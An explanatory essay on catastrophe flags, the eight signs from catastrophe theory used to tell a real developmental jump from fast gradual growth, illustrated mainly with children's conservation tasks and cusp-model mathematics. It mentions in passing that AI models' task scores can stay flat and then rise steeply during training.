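# Catastrophe flags: testing whether development really jumps, in children and in trained AI models

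## What separates a real jump in development from fast growth?

Catastrophe flags are eight observable signs that a system has jumped from one stable state to another, rather than moved there quickly through the states in between. They come from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how gradual changes in causes can produce abrupt effects. *Stagewise cognitive development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) proposed using them to test the long-standing question of whether children's thinking develops in stages. People who train AI models now face a similar question, because a model's score on a task can stay flat for much of its training and then climb steeply.

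The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided the growth of thinking into four stages: sensorimotor, preoperational, concrete-operational and formal-operational. According to *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children* (Fischer and Bullock, 1984), middle-class Western children enter the concrete-operational stage at about six or seven and the formal-operational stage at ten to twelve. A child in the concrete-operational stage can reason logically about concrete objects and events. The best-known test of whether a child has reached this stage is the conservation task. Conservation is the understanding that an amount stays the same when its shape or container changes.

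In the version with liquid, an experimenter shows the child two identical glasses, equally full, and the child agrees that they hold the same amount. The experimenter then pours the liquid from one glass into a narrower one, where it stands higher, and asks which glass has more now, or whether they are still equal. A child who conserves says they are equal, while a non-conserving child consistently picks the taller column. Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, point out that the lowest scores on a conservation test are therefore systematically worse than guessing, because these children are following a wrong rule. Experimenters run the same test with two balls of clay, rolling one into a sausage, or with two rows of coins, spreading one out.

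Nobody disputes that children fail the task when they are young and pass it when they are older. Piaget made the stronger claim that the boundaries between stages lie in the child. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) quotes a passage in which he denied that stages were "subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker" in a continuous development.

Piaget offered five criteria for identifying stages of development. The most prominent was that the stages always come in the same order. Brainerd objected that a fixed order often follows from the way researchers define the stages. In Piaget's stages of number, for example, a child at stage II can match two rows of objects one to one, and a child at stage III can also keep the match in mind after someone disturbs the rows. Because stage III includes the stage II ability, no child could reach stage III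 first, whether development is smooth or abrupt.

By 1984 Fischer and Bullock were blaming "fuzzy criteria" for much of the confusion. They concluded, against Piaget, that children's behaviour changes gradually, at different rates in different domains, and that different children develop in different ways. Many researchers, including some Piagetians, had already given up the strong version of Piaget's claim. In *Detection of developmental transitions*, Hartelman and Molenaar add that the debate stalled for a long time because its participants never agreed on what a stage or a transition was. Authors often described a transition as a "large and rapid change", which doesn't tell an experimenter how large or how rapid the change must be. In their 1995 chapter, van der Maas and Molenaar say the lack of criteria was an important reason why psychologists lost interest in Piaget's programme.

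Piaget believed that children jump in development, and that they jump on many tasks together, since a stage is meant to cover a whole way of thinking. In the textbook *Complex Systems Research in Psychology*, van der Maas (2024) concedes that the evidence for jumps on many tasks together is poor. A child may learn conservation of volume two years after conservation of number, which does not fit a single stage, even though the learning of each task seems rather sudden. So a jump on one task, which is what the catastrophe flags test for, could be real even if the general theory of stages is wrong.

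### Stability instead of speed

In a real jump, unlike fast growth, the system could not have stopped partway. The change doesn't have to happen within a set time. The climate takes hundreds of years to pass into an ice age, and van der Maas still counts that as a transition.

The behavioural variable is the quantity that may jump, such as a child's score on a conservation test. A control variable is a condition that changes smoothly and drives the behaviour. A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if a small disturbance sends the system towards another state. A discontinuity, or real jump, is a change from one stable state to another that happens when a control variable changes slightly and smoothly, because no state in between is stable. A steep curve can also come from gradual acceleration, which is fast growth through intermediate states that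 are all stable.

The difference is usually pictured as a ball in a landscape. The ball's position is the behaviour, and the control variable changes the shape of the ground. Under gradual acceleration there is only one valley, which slides sideways, perhaps very quickly, and the ball stays at or near the bottom. In a jump there are two valleys. The one that holds the ball grows shallower until it disappears, and the ball rolls into the other. Rolling takes time, so the ball can be observed at every position along the way, but it could not have rested at any of them.

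In principle, we can therefore distinguish a jump from gradual change decisively by holding the control variable still when the change is halfway. The behaviour stays at its intermediate value if the process is gradual, but keeps changing until it reaches a stable state if the process is a jump.

A child who has started to get conservation questions right might score 6 out of 12. If everything driving the improvement then stopped, a child who had been growing gradually would keep scoring about 6, but the score of a child in the middle of a jump would drift toward the low or high end of the scale.

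Nobody can run this experiment so cleanly on a child. In 1995 van der Maas and Molenaar tentatively suggested two control variables for conservation: how misleading the glasses look, and the child's cognitive capacity. An experimenter can change the glasses and occupy part of a child's attention with a second task, but cannot pause the child's development for a month, so psychologists have needed indirect signs of a jump.

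### Why a curve cannot decide

The obvious shortcut is to plot scores against age and look for a step. It can fail in either direction.

Averaging scores across children hides jumps that happen at different ages. Suppose each child in a group goes from 0 to 12 correct answers overnight, and the ages at which they jump are normally distributed with a mean of 6.5 years and a standard deviation of 1 year. The group's average at any age is 12 times the share of children who have jumped by then, so it rises gradually.

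| Age | Children who have jumped | Average score out of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 | 2% | 0.3 |
| 5.5 | 16% | 1.9 |
| 6.5 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 7.5 | 84% | 10.1 |
| 8.5 | 98% | 11.7 |

This is a gentle S-shaped curve that takes about four years to climb. Even at its steepest, at age 6.5, it rises by only about five questions a year, although every child in the group made the whole change in one night. If each child in another group improved slowly along exactly this curve, the two groups would have the same average at every age. But at 6.5 the slow climbers would all score about 6, while half the jumpers would score 0 and the other half 12. Averaging removes this difference, so a smooth group curve is no evidence against jumps.

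Following each child separately removes this problem, but then the gaps between tests matter. If a child improves steadily over eight weeks and the study tests every 26 weeks, there is about a three in ten chance that a test will fall within those eight weeks and record an intermediate score. Otherwise, the record will show a low score followed by a high one, which looks just like a jump.

Adolph, Robinson and colleagues (2008), in *What Is the Shape of Developmental Change?*, measured how gaps between tests distort the apparent shape of development. They took daily records of 32 motor skills over infants' first 18 months, removed observations to imitate studies that test every 2 to 31 days, and interpolated over the gaps. Skills that came and went in the daily records then seemed to appear in a single step, and the estimated ages of onset became less accurate. These errors were severe once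 the gap exceeded seven days. They concluded that the testing schedules typical of developmental research may be too sparse to show the shape of the change at all. Conservation may well fluctuate less from day to day than motor skills do, but the warning applies to any study with long gaps between tests.

Scoring with a pass mark can also make steady growth look like a jump. If a researcher records only "pass" or "fail", with a pass mark of, say, 10 out of 12, a child who improves by one question a month fails for many months and then suddenly passes. Van der Maas and Molenaar addressed a version of this objection, because each answer on their conservation test is marked either right or wrong. They replied that the total score over a set of such questions is in principle a continuous scale. They also noted that on other tests made of equally difficult questions, total scores cluster around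 a single value, so right-or-wrong marking does not by itself split children into two groups.

Even if a study avoids all of these traps by testing individual children often with a fine-grained score, a steep rise does not prove that development jumped, because continuous growth can also be fast. In *A Dynamic Systems Model of Cognitive and Language Growth*, van Geert (1991) modelled cognitive growth as a form of logistic growth, which speeds up at first and then levels off towards a ceiling. Hartelman and Molenaar use a logistic curve as their example of a rapid acceleration that is not a transition. With the right settings the curve can be very steep, and van der Maas says that an acceleration and a jump may produce exactly the same record over time. When van der Maas and Molenaar tested children repeatedly over seven months and found sharp rises between consecutive sessions, they accepted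 that a continuous acceleration could still explain them.

### How the signs reached psychology

Jansen and van der Maas write in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001) that continuous and discontinuous development can be hard to tell apart without a formal model that supplies the criteria. Catastrophe theory, which the French mathematician René Thom developed in the 1960s, was a candidate for that model. A catastrophe here is an abrupt change of state. Thom proved that abrupt changes take only seven basic forms in systems that settle into the low points of a landscape and have no more than four control variables. This result is attractive in psychology, where few researchers can write down equations for what they study. The form that matters here is the cusp model, the simplest in which two smoothly varying control variables can produce either gradual change or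 jumps.

Christopher Zeeman made catastrophe theory famous with a 1976 *Scientific American* article that applied it to the behavioural and social sciences. Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such applications in *Nature* the following year, complaining among other things that they made no testable predictions and that nobody could decide whether data fitted a cusp. Van der Maas grants that Zeeman's early work inferred cusps from data rather superficially.

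Robert Gilmore's 1981 textbook *Catastrophe Theory for Scientists and Engineers* listed signs of a jump that an observer can look for in behaviour, mostly without knowing the equations or even the control variables. Peter Preece had already proposed a cusp model of conservation in 1980. Molenaar, who was then supervising van der Maas's doctoral research, had the idea of using Gilmore's signs to test Piaget's transition, and their 1992 paper in *Psychological Review* set out the case. Developmental psychologists were already looking for some of these signs one at a time, including growth spurts, two clusters of scores and unusually variable answers. Van der Maas and Molenaar showed that one model implied all the signs, so methods that had developed separately could be combined into a single test.

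These are the eight flags:

- **Sudden jump:** the behaviour moves from one level to a clearly different one in a short time.
- **Bimodality:** scores gather around two values.
- **Inaccessibility:** scores between the two values are unstable, so the system does not stay there.
- **Hysteresis:** the jump up and the jump back happen at different values of the control variable.
- **Divergence:** nearly identical starting points end in different states as the splitting variable rises, the splitting variable being the condition that decides whether change is gradual or jumps.
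- **Anomalous variance:** behaviour fluctuates more near a jump.
- **Divergence of linear response:** a small disturbance has a larger effect near a jump.
- **Critical slowing down:** recovery from a small disturbance takes longer near a jump.

According to the 1992 argument, researchers should expect to find these signs wherever there is a genuine transition. But they can only use the signs to test for a transition if gradual acceleration doesn't produce them too. Is that true for children learning to conserve and for AI models in training?

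## Why does the cusp model predict eight signs of a jump?

All eight signs follow from one formula for the shape of the ground under the ball. The sudden jump, bimodality, inaccessibility, hysteresis and divergence come from the number of valleys. The other three signs come from how flat a valley becomes shortly before it disappears.

### The shape of the ground

Let y be the behavioural variable, which is the ball's position, and let V(y) be the height of the ground at that position. Mathematicians call V a potential. The ball rolls downhill as if through syrup, so it builds up no momentum, and its speed depends only on the slope V′:

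dy/dt = −V′(y)

The simplest valley is V(y) = y²/2 − αy. Its slope is y − α, so its lowest point is at y = α, and changing α slides the valley sideways. This single valley represents gradual acceleration, and its curvature stays the same however fast it slides.

The cusp model adds a fourth power, which allows a second valley:

V(y) = y⁴/4 − βy²/2 − αy

The normal variable α tilts the ground, so that a positive α lowers the right-hand side. The splitting variable β raises a hump in the middle when it is positive. Van der Maas's favourite illustration is a business card held upright, where a sideways push is the normal variable and downward pressure is the splitting variable. If you only push the card sideways, it bends smoothly and returns to the centre when you let go. If you also press down, it buckles to the left or right and stays there after the sideways push stops. To bring it to the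 other side you have to push until it snaps over, and you can't make it rest in the middle.

The ball can rest only where the ground is level, so its equilibria are the solutions of V′(y) = 0:

y³ − βy − α = 0

An equilibrium is stable if the ground curves upward there, meaning the second derivative V″ = 3y² − β is positive. If V″ is negative, the ball is on top of a hump.

This cubic equation can have three solutions for the same α and β. In 1995 van der Maas and Molenaar contrasted this with ordinary regression, where a formula gives exactly one value of y for each combination of conditions. A smooth formula of that kind can make y accelerate, but y can only jump if the researcher adds a step. In the cusp equation, y can jump without an added step because solutions vanish as α and β change smoothly.

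A valley vanishes when its lowest point meets the top of the hump. At that moment the ground is level and has no curvature, so two equations hold together:

y³ − βy − α = 0 and 3y² − β = 0

The second equation gives y² = β/3. Rearranging the first gives α = y(y² − β), which is then −2βy/3. Squaring this and replacing y² by β/3 gives α² = 4β³/27, or

27α² = 4β³

These are the edges of the bifurcation set, the region in which two valleys exist. On a map with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis, the edges are two curves that start at α = β = 0 and spread apart as β grows. The sharp point where they meet is the cusp.

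(Readers who look up the originals should check the letters. The 1995 chapter uses a for the splitting variable and b for the normal one, while the 2024 textbook mostly has them the other way round.)

### Raising and lowering the normal variable

Take β = 3. The edges are then where 27α² = 108, at α = −2 and α = 2. Solving the cubic for several values of α gives these equilibria:

| α | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state |
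| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 | −2.10 | none | none |
| −1 | −1.88 | 0.35 | 1.53 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| 3 | none | none | 2.10 |

The ball starts in the only valley at α = −3, and α rises slowly. The ball creeps from y = −2.10 to −1.73 at α = 0, and then on towards −1. A second valley appears at α = −2 and is the deeper one once α passes 0, but the hump blocks the ball from reaching it. At α = 2 the lower valley disappears at y = −1, and the ball rolls to the upper valley at y = 2, which is the sudden jump. An arbitrarily small increase in α has moved the behaviour by 3, although a change in α from 0 to 1 moved it by only 0.2.

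The jump can be slow. Suppose α stops at 2.01, just past the edge. The ground near y = −1 is then almost level, and a ball there takes almost nine units of time to reach −0.5. It then gets from −0.5 to 1.5 in less than one unit. Someone who measured it early could easily think it had come to rest.

When α is lowered again, the ball stays in the upper valley past α = 2, until that valley disappears at α = −2 and the ball falls from y = 1 to y = −2. The jump up and the jump back are 4 units of α apart, which is hysteresis. Between α = −2 and α = 2, the state depends on past as well as present conditions. At α = 1, for example, the ball is at −1.53 if α has risen from below −2 and at 1.88 if α has come down from above 2. Zeeman made the same point in *Catastrophe Theory* (1976) about a dog that is both enraged and afraid. To predict whether it will attack or flee, one needs to know which emotion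 came first.

The size of the gap depends on the splitting variable, β. At β = 1 the edges are at about −0.38 and 0.38, so the two jumps are only 0.77 apart. A researcher studying a system with a low β would need to control α much more finely to see any hysteresis.

Bimodality and inaccessibility follow from the same table. If many copies of the system, all with β = 3 but with different values of α between −2 and 2, come to rest with some in each valley, their positions form two clusters, one at −1 or below and the other at 1 or above. No copy will rest between −1 and 1, because V″ = 3y² − 3 is negative there.

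These two signs are easy to confuse because both concern a lack of scores in the middle, but inaccessibility means that a system put in the gap does not stay there. At α = 0, a ball placed at 0.5 rolls to 1.73, and a ball placed at −0.5 rolls to −1.73. A ball exactly at 0 could balance in theory, but the slightest disturbance would send it one way or the other.

### Raising the splitting variable

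Divergence occurs when a small difference between two systems grows large as β rises. For example, two otherwise identical systems might have slightly different tilts, α = 0.01 and α = −0.01. At β = −1 each has a single valley, and their balls rest at about 0.01 and −0.01. As β passes zero, a hump begins to grow near the middle, and each ball stays on the side to which its tilt has already moved it. By β = 3 the balls are at 1.73 and −1.73. The distance between them has grown from 0.02 to about 3.5, although the difference in α never changed.

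Neither ball jumped, since each stayed at the bottom of a valley throughout. So a system can reach either state smoothly if its route goes around the cusp point. With β = 3 and the ball in the lower valley, we could lower β until only one valley is left, raise α, and then raise β back to 3. The ball would arrive in the upper valley without jumping. If we then lowered α with β still at 3, it would jump back down. Petraitis and Dudgeon (2015), in *Cusps and butterflies*, a review for marine ecologists, count such "one-jump paths" as a ninth hallmark of catastrophes. These paths aren't among the eight flags that van der Maas and Molenaar took from Gilmore, but they matter for interpreting those flags, because one person might change gradually and another jump even if the same cusp model describes both.

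Van der Maas and Molenaar point out that hysteresis and divergence are the only flags that require a researcher to know a control variable and change it. They also considered these two flags unique to catastrophe models, so a researcher who doesn't know what drives a change can't collect some of the strongest evidence.

### How a valley flattens before it disappears

So far the ball has moved only when the ground made it move. Real systems are never this quiet, and the simplest way to include disturbances is to add random kicks:

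dy = −V′(y) dt + σ dW

Here dW is a stream of small independent kicks and σ is their strength. Van der Maas stresses that these kicks differ from measurement error. A kick moves the ball, which then continues from its new position, whereas a misread score leaves the ball where it was.

Near the bottom of a valley, the slope is roughly V″ times the distance from the bottom. If u is that distance, the equation becomes

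du = −V″u dt + σ dW

and the three remaining flags can be read from it.

Critical slowing down appears in the recovery from a single kick. If no more kicks follow, u shrinks in proportion to exp(−V″t), so it falls to about 37% of its initial size after a time 1/V″. This time is longer in a flatter valley, where V″ is smaller.

Divergence of linear response occurs because the same steady push moves the ball further in a flatter valley. A push of size δ has the same effect as raising α by δ and moves the resting point by about δ/V″, where V″ is smaller in a flatter valley.

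Anomalous variance arises when the kicks continue. They add σ² to the average of u² per unit of time, while the pull of the valley removes 2V″ times that average. The two effects balance when the variance is σ²/(2V″). In *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis* (2001), Berglund and Gentz prove for this potential, with β = 1, a slowly changing α and weak noise, that the ball's typical spread around its moving valley has the size this formula implies.

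All three quantities are proportional to 1/V″, so they rise together. The next table shows the lower valley for β = 3 as α approaches the edge at 2.

| α | Lower stable state | V″ | Recovery time, 1/V″ | Variance, response and recovery time relative to α = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.73 | 6.00 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.53 | 4.04 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −1.38 | 2.75 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 5.2 |
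| 1.99 | −1.06 | 0.35 | 2.83 | 17 |

Most of the increase comes very late. Halfway from α = 0 to the edge, the three quantities have grown by only 50%, and they reach five times their initial size 95% of the way there. The standard deviation, which measures the width of the fluctuations, is the square root of the variance, so it has only slightly more than doubled by then. A study with widely spaced measurements could miss the rise completely.

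At the edge, V″ is zero and 1/V″ is infinite. Fluctuations don't become infinite there, because the approximation behind these formulas holds only for small u in a valley with some curvature. With noise, the ball will usually have left the valley before that point.

These signs can also appear without a second valley. At α = 0 and β = −0.1, which is outside the bifurcation set, the only valley is at y = 0. Its V″ is just 0.1, so the ball takes ten times as long to recover as it does at β = −1. If α then changes, y moves smoothly and steeply through states that are all stable. Van der Maas and Molenaar say that three of the flags can occur outside the bifurcation set, and Petraitis and Dudgeon warn ecologists that critical slowing down also accompanies smooth, threshold-like shifts. Under the formula, these signs should appear before a jump, but they cannot prove that one is coming.

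### How noise removes hysteresis

If the kicks are strong enough, the ball can cross the hump while its own valley still exists. How often it is found at each position then depends on the height of the ground. If α and β stay fixed for a very long time, the downhill movement and the random spreading come into balance, and the probability density of y is proportional to

exp(−2V(y)/σ²)

Van der Maas's textbook omits the 2 for the same equation. This leaves the peaks in the same places, at the bottoms of the valleys, but makes them look much less distinct. With α = 0, β = 3 and σ = 1, the hump is 2.25 higher than the valley floors, so the ball is exp(4.5), or about 90, times as likely to be near a valley bottom as near the top of the hump. Without the 2, the ratio would be only about 9.5. At σ = 3, the correct ratio is only 1.6, and even bimodality would be hard to see.

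In Van der Maas's simulation with α = 0, β = 1 and σ = 0.4, the state jumps back and forth between the two valleys over 1,000 units of time, although neither control variable changes. At σ = 0.1 or less, it tends to stay in the valley where it began.

The average wait for a crossing grows exponentially with the height of the hump divided by σ². At α = 0.5 and β = 3, a ball in the lower valley has to climb about 1.45. Under Kramers's formula, a standard approximation, the average wait is roughly 30 units of time if σ = 1 and about 175,000 if σ = 0.5. Whether an experimenter sees hysteresis therefore depends on how long the experiment lasts compared with this wait.

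If the experimenter changes α much more slowly than the ball crosses the hump, the ball spends most of its time in whichever valley is deeper. For σ = 1, it spends about 96% of its time in the upper valley at α = 0.5, and the same share in the lower valley at α = −0.5. The switch happens around α = 0, where the valleys are equally deep, whether α is rising or falling. This is called the Maxwell pattern. The system still has two stable states with a gap between them, so a lack of hysteresis doesn't show that change was gradual. Van der Maas concludes that demonstrating hysteresis requires precise experimental control.

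Between these extremes, noise narrows the hysteresis loop without closing it. Berglund and Gentz calculated by how much for β = 1, with α swinging up and down and random kicks acting on the state. When the noise level σ is above a threshold that depends on how fast and how far α swings, the jumps typically come early by an amount of order σ^(4/3). The example with β = 3 shows where this power comes from. Close to the edge, the height the ball must climb is about 0.77 × (2 − α)^(3/2). Crossing becomes likely when that height is comparable to σ², which happens at a distance 2 − α proportional to σ^(4/3).

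Zeeman notes that boiling and condensation ordinarily happen at the same temperature and pressure, so these jumps show no hysteresis. Under special circumstances, however, a liquid can stay liquid above its boiling point and a vapour can cool below the point where it should condense, so the jumps are delayed and hysteresis appears.

Noise also interferes with divergence. In the earlier example, a tilt of 0.01 decided which valley each ball entered, but a modest kick at the moment of splitting could easily outweigh that tilt. *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* (2001) calculates how noise affects the probability of entering each valley. A group of systems would still separate into two clusters, but the researcher could no longer predict from the starting points which cluster each system would join. For these reasons, Petraitis and Dudgeon caution that hysteresis and divergence may not occur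 in noisy systems.

### What the theory takes for granted

*Catastrophe theory* (Gilmore, 1987) defines elementary catastrophe theory as the study of the equilibria of gradient dynamical systems, which move downhill on some potential. If behaviour depends on a single quantity y that changes according to a smooth rule, a potential V always exists, because one can construct it by adding up the slopes. Assuming that a potential exists becomes a serious restriction when several quantities drive one another, because they may then cycle forever, which a system that always moves downhill cannot do.

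Zeeman acknowledged that this applies to the brain. Its alpha rhythm is a repeating cycle, and the rules for jumps between cycles were not yet known. He still thought that the elementary catastrophes gave meaningful models of some brain activity, particularly moods. But he called his models of behaviour phenomenological, meaning that they describe a pattern without explaining its cause. Physicists can rewrite van der Waals's equation, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of liquids and gases, as a cusp. Psychologists rarely have such an equation, so they assume the potential and test its consequences.

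The theory also assumes that the system is almost always close to equilibrium. Diener and Poston (1981), in *On the Perfect Delay Convention or the Revolt of the Slaved Variables*, state more precisely that while the potential stays fixed, the distance between the state and a minimum usually shrinks exponentially. The control variables must therefore change slowly compared with the recovery time for the ball to keep up with a moving valley.

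No real experiment meets this condition close to an edge, because the recovery time there grows without limit. With weak noise, the ball lags and jumps a little after its valley disappears, and a faster change in α makes the delay longer. Even a ball that never leaves its valley lags slightly, so its paths up and back form a narrow loop. Berglund and Gentz therefore define hysteresis by what remains as the changes become infinitely slow. The loop caused by lag alone shrinks to nothing, while the loop with two jumps keeps a nonzero area (1.5 for β = 1). An experimenter can look for this difference by repeating the test more slowly, though with noise this also gives the ball more time to cross early.

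Finally, Thom's theorem lets us turn the true potential into the cusp formula, near the point where one valley splits into two, by smoothly stretching and bending the variables. This preserves the number of valleys, the hump between them and the order in which they appear and vanish, but it can change the numerical values. We therefore shouldn't expect a test score to jump from −1 to 2, or the two halves of a hysteresis loop to be equally wide.

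Probability distributions are less robust to changes of scale. The area under a distribution must stay 1, so stretching part of the scale lowers the curve there and squeezing it raises the curve. Van der Maas warns that this can change the number of peaks, even though the number of valleys stays the same. The number of clusters a researcher finds in test scores can therefore depend on the test's scale as well as on the behaviour of the people who take it.

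## How are the signs measured, and which can gradual change imitate?

Most of the statistical tests for the flags are standard. Choosing what to test a jump against is harder, because data that contradict slow, steady growth may still fit fast growth.

### Sudden jumps and clusters of scores

To find a jump in one person's scores, researchers use change-point analysis. A program finds the moment at which the scores before and after differ most, then estimates how often such a large difference would occur by chance if nothing had changed. Van der Maas applies this to the weekly depression scores of a patient who gradually stopped taking antidepressants and did not know when the dose went down. The program found a jump at week 18. If nothing had changed, the probability of such a large difference would have been .005.

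That assumption is easy to reject. A patient who got steadily worse over three weeks would contradict it too. A fairer comparison is with logistic growth, in which the share of correct answers (or any other score between 0 and 1) at time t is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the midpoint, where p is 50%, and k is the growth rate. Going from 10% to 90% takes (2 ln 9)/k, or 4.39/k. If k is above 4.39 per week, the climb takes less than a week, so at most one weekly test will fall within it. Daily tests would show that the growth is gradual, unless it takes less than a day.

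Bimodality is much easier to test for, since it requires testing many people only once each. The usual tool is a mixture model, which treats the scores as coming from two hidden groups and estimates the size and average of each. Researchers then compare its fit with that of another model, often using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for the better model.

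In *It's a Catastrophe!*, Visser and Speekenbrink (2014) fitted such a model to the answers of 779 people to four questions about a balance scale. Of these people, 202 answered none correctly, 449 answered all four correctly, and only 128 answered one to three correctly. The best model had one group with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly and another with a 5% chance. Its BIC was 1,822, compared with 3,577 for a single group and 2,647 for a regression in which the chance of success rises smoothly with age.

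The regression is a weak alternative, though, because it gives everyone of the same age the same chance of success. Its estimates (15% at age 6 and 96% at age 16) imply that going from 10% to 90% takes about nine years. Averaging over people who change at different ages produces this kind of slow group curve. A stronger alternative would be a model in which each child follows their own steep logistic curve.

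If we test each child once, at times spread evenly over the four years around the child's own midpoint, the share we catch between 10% and 90% is 4.39/k divided by 4.

| Growth rate k, per year | Time from 10% to 90% | Children between 10% and 90% | Children in each outer cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 11 weeks | 5.5% | 47% |
| 5 | 10.5 months | 22% | 39% |
| 2 | 2.2 years | 55% | 23% |

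If scores were spread evenly over the scale, 80% of the children would be in the middle. Even at k = 2, far fewer are, because children spend the least time at the scores where growth is fastest. The density of scores is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is lowest at 50% whatever the growth rate. So logistic growth produces two clusters without any jump, as long as the sample covers the whole period of growth.

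We can try the same arithmetic on the balance-scale scores. If people's distances from their own midpoints were spread evenly over ten years, and each person took two years to go from a 10% to a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, about 17% would get one, two or three of the four questions right. In the data, 16% did. The real scores lean more towards three right than this simple model predicts, so it doesn't fully explain them, but it shows that gradual change can also produce a shortage of middle scores.

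A mixture model can fit two groups better than one even when the distribution has only one peak. Van der Maas and Molenaar point out that the model can give both groups the same average, with one much more spread out than the other. They preferred to fit the probability distribution of the cusp, which can only have two peaks if there is a dip between them.

Bimodality is still useful as a first screen. Van der Maas recommends starting with it and reconsidering the hypothesis if it isn't found. He often looked for it in measures of arithmetic learning, never found anything convincing, and changed his mind about whether there was a transition.

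### Trying to stay in the middle

Inaccessibility is the flag that bears most directly on acceleration. Testing it means getting someone into the middle and seeing whether they remain there.

Dutilh and colleagues tried this in 2011 with adults who had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. Van der Maas, who worked on the study, expected people under time pressure to switch from careful answers, which are almost always right, to fast guesses, which are right half the time. In the competing models, a person answers once the evidence collected reaches some boundary. Someone who lowered that boundary by the right amount could keep their accuracy steady at 75%.

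The researchers therefore paid participants mainly for finishing each series as close as possible to 75% correct, without telling them how long a series would be. Participants reached this target by switching between guessing and careful answering, even under instructions that followed the boundary model. The switching could not be detected from an average score, since an even mix of guesses and careful answers also averages 75%.

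Gradual change could still explain this result. Alternating earned the reward, so participants may have chosen it even though they could have kept up a steady middle pace. The instructions make this less likely, but a reward that alternating could not earn would have made the test stricter. Even so, acceleration explains this evidence much less easily than it explains a histogram with few scores in the middle.

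### Sweeping a condition up and down

To test for hysteresis, an experimenter slowly raises the normal variable, then lowers it, and records the value at which the behaviour switches in each direction. Perception is convenient for this because the experimenter controls the picture. Ploeger, van der Maas and Hartelman (2002), in *Stochastic catastrophe analysis of switches in the perception of apparent motion*, flashed two lights at opposite corners of a rectangle, then two at the other corners. Viewers see the lights move either vertically or horizontally, depending on the ratio of the rectangle's height to its width. When the ratio changed gradually, the perceived motion switched at one value and switched back at another.

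Slow reporting could produce the same result. If the ratio changes by 0.1 a second and viewers take half a second to respond, the ratio has moved 0.05 past the switch by the time they report it. The two switches then appear 0.1 apart, even if perception changed at the same ratio both times. Ploeger and her colleagues dealt with this by varying the length of the trials and asking for a response only after each one ended. If a viewer reports vertical motion after a short trial and horizontal motion after a slightly longer one, the switch must have happened between the two end points, however long the viewer takes to answer. This method doesn't remove a lag in perception itself, which only slower sweeps can expose.

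When behaviour is noisy, it may not be obvious when a switch happened. A hidden Markov model helps with this. Like a mixture model, it has two hidden states with different typical behaviour, but it also estimates the probability of switching states between trials. This probability can depend on the control variable.

Visser and Speekenbrink fitted one to 439 trials from a single participant in another experiment by Dutilh and colleagues. The reward moved back and forth between favouring speed and favouring accuracy. In one state the participant took about 250 milliseconds to answer and was right 53% of the time, and in the other the participant took about 600 milliseconds and was right 90% of the time. On a scale where 1 means that only accuracy is rewarded, the chance of switching from guessing to careful answering reached 50% at 0.46, and the chance of switching back reached 50% at 0.21.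 Forcing the two values to be equal made the fit significantly worse, raising the BIC from 553 to 600.

This shows that the switch points differed in this person's data, but not why. Someone who needs several trials to notice that the reward has changed will also switch late in both directions, and a hidden Markov model fitted at a single sweep speed cannot distinguish this delay from two stable states.

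Testing for divergence requires an experimenter to raise the splitting variable, but researchers have mostly compared people who already differ on it. In a Dutch survey, 1,387 people rated on a five-point scale whether companies should let workers share in profits as much as shareholders do. Visser and Speekenbrink used involvement in politics as the splitting variable. At low involvement, both groups in their mixture model averaged 2.93. At high involvement, one group averaged 4.32 and the other 2.31. This looks like divergence, but the BIC for two groups was only 3 points better than for one, which corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favor of two.

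People can also drift apart in an ordinary regression model. Suppose each person's resting point is y = αβ, the product of their leaning (α) and their involvement (β), with only one valley. People with leanings of 0.5 and −0.5 then end up at 2 and −2 when β reaches 4. In the cusp model, much smaller leanings of 0.01 and −0.01 led to 1.73 and −1.73 by β = 3. The regression would need β = 173 to produce the same result. Divergence is therefore good evidence for the cusp model if people started from nearly identical leanings, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show that they did. Strong opinions may also lead people to get involved, rather than the reverse.

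### Fluctuations and recovery

The direct way to measure the three remaining flags is to disturb a system repeatedly while a control variable changes, and record how far it moves each time and how long it takes to return. Van der Maas and Molenaar did not test slowing down or the response to disturbances in their conservation experiments, but they suggested that reaction times might make such tests possible.

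Psychologists usually rely on the disturbances of everyday life and measure the variance and autocorrelation in a moving window of recent observations. Autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the next, and it is higher when a disturbance takes longer to fade. Near the bottom of a valley, the autocorrelation between measurements a time Δ apart is exp(−V″Δ).

The choice of Δ strongly affects how easily we can detect a rise in autocorrelation. Suppose a person's mood recovers from a setback in two hours at first, and in 20 hours shortly before a transition. If we measure every three hours, the autocorrelation rises from 0.22 to 0.86. If we measure once a day, it rises from almost zero to 0.30, which is much harder to detect in a few weeks of noisy reports.

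The cusp model produces anomalous variance even where there is no jump, as in the earlier example of a flat single valley at β = −0.1. In 1995 van der Maas and Molenaar called anomalous variance unique to the cusp model, on the grounds that it had not been derived from other mathematical models. That may have been true of the rival models of conservation they had in mind. The next table follows the valley at β = −0.1 as α rises slowly from −0.5 to 0.5.

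| α | Only stable state | V″ | Variance and recovery time relative to α = −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | 1.80 | 1 |
| −0.1 | −0.39 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.80 | 1 |

With weak noise, the variance and recovery time grow 18-fold and then fall back. At β = 3, where there was a real jump at α = 2, they had grown 17-fold by α = 1.99. An observer who saw only the fluctuations could not tell the two cases apart. In the first case, y also changes fastest when the fluctuations are largest, but every value it passes through is stable, and a single flat valley imitates all three flags at once. The 1995 chapter concedes that three flags can occur outside the bifurcation set, which is hard to reconcile with treating anomalous variance as sufficient evidence.

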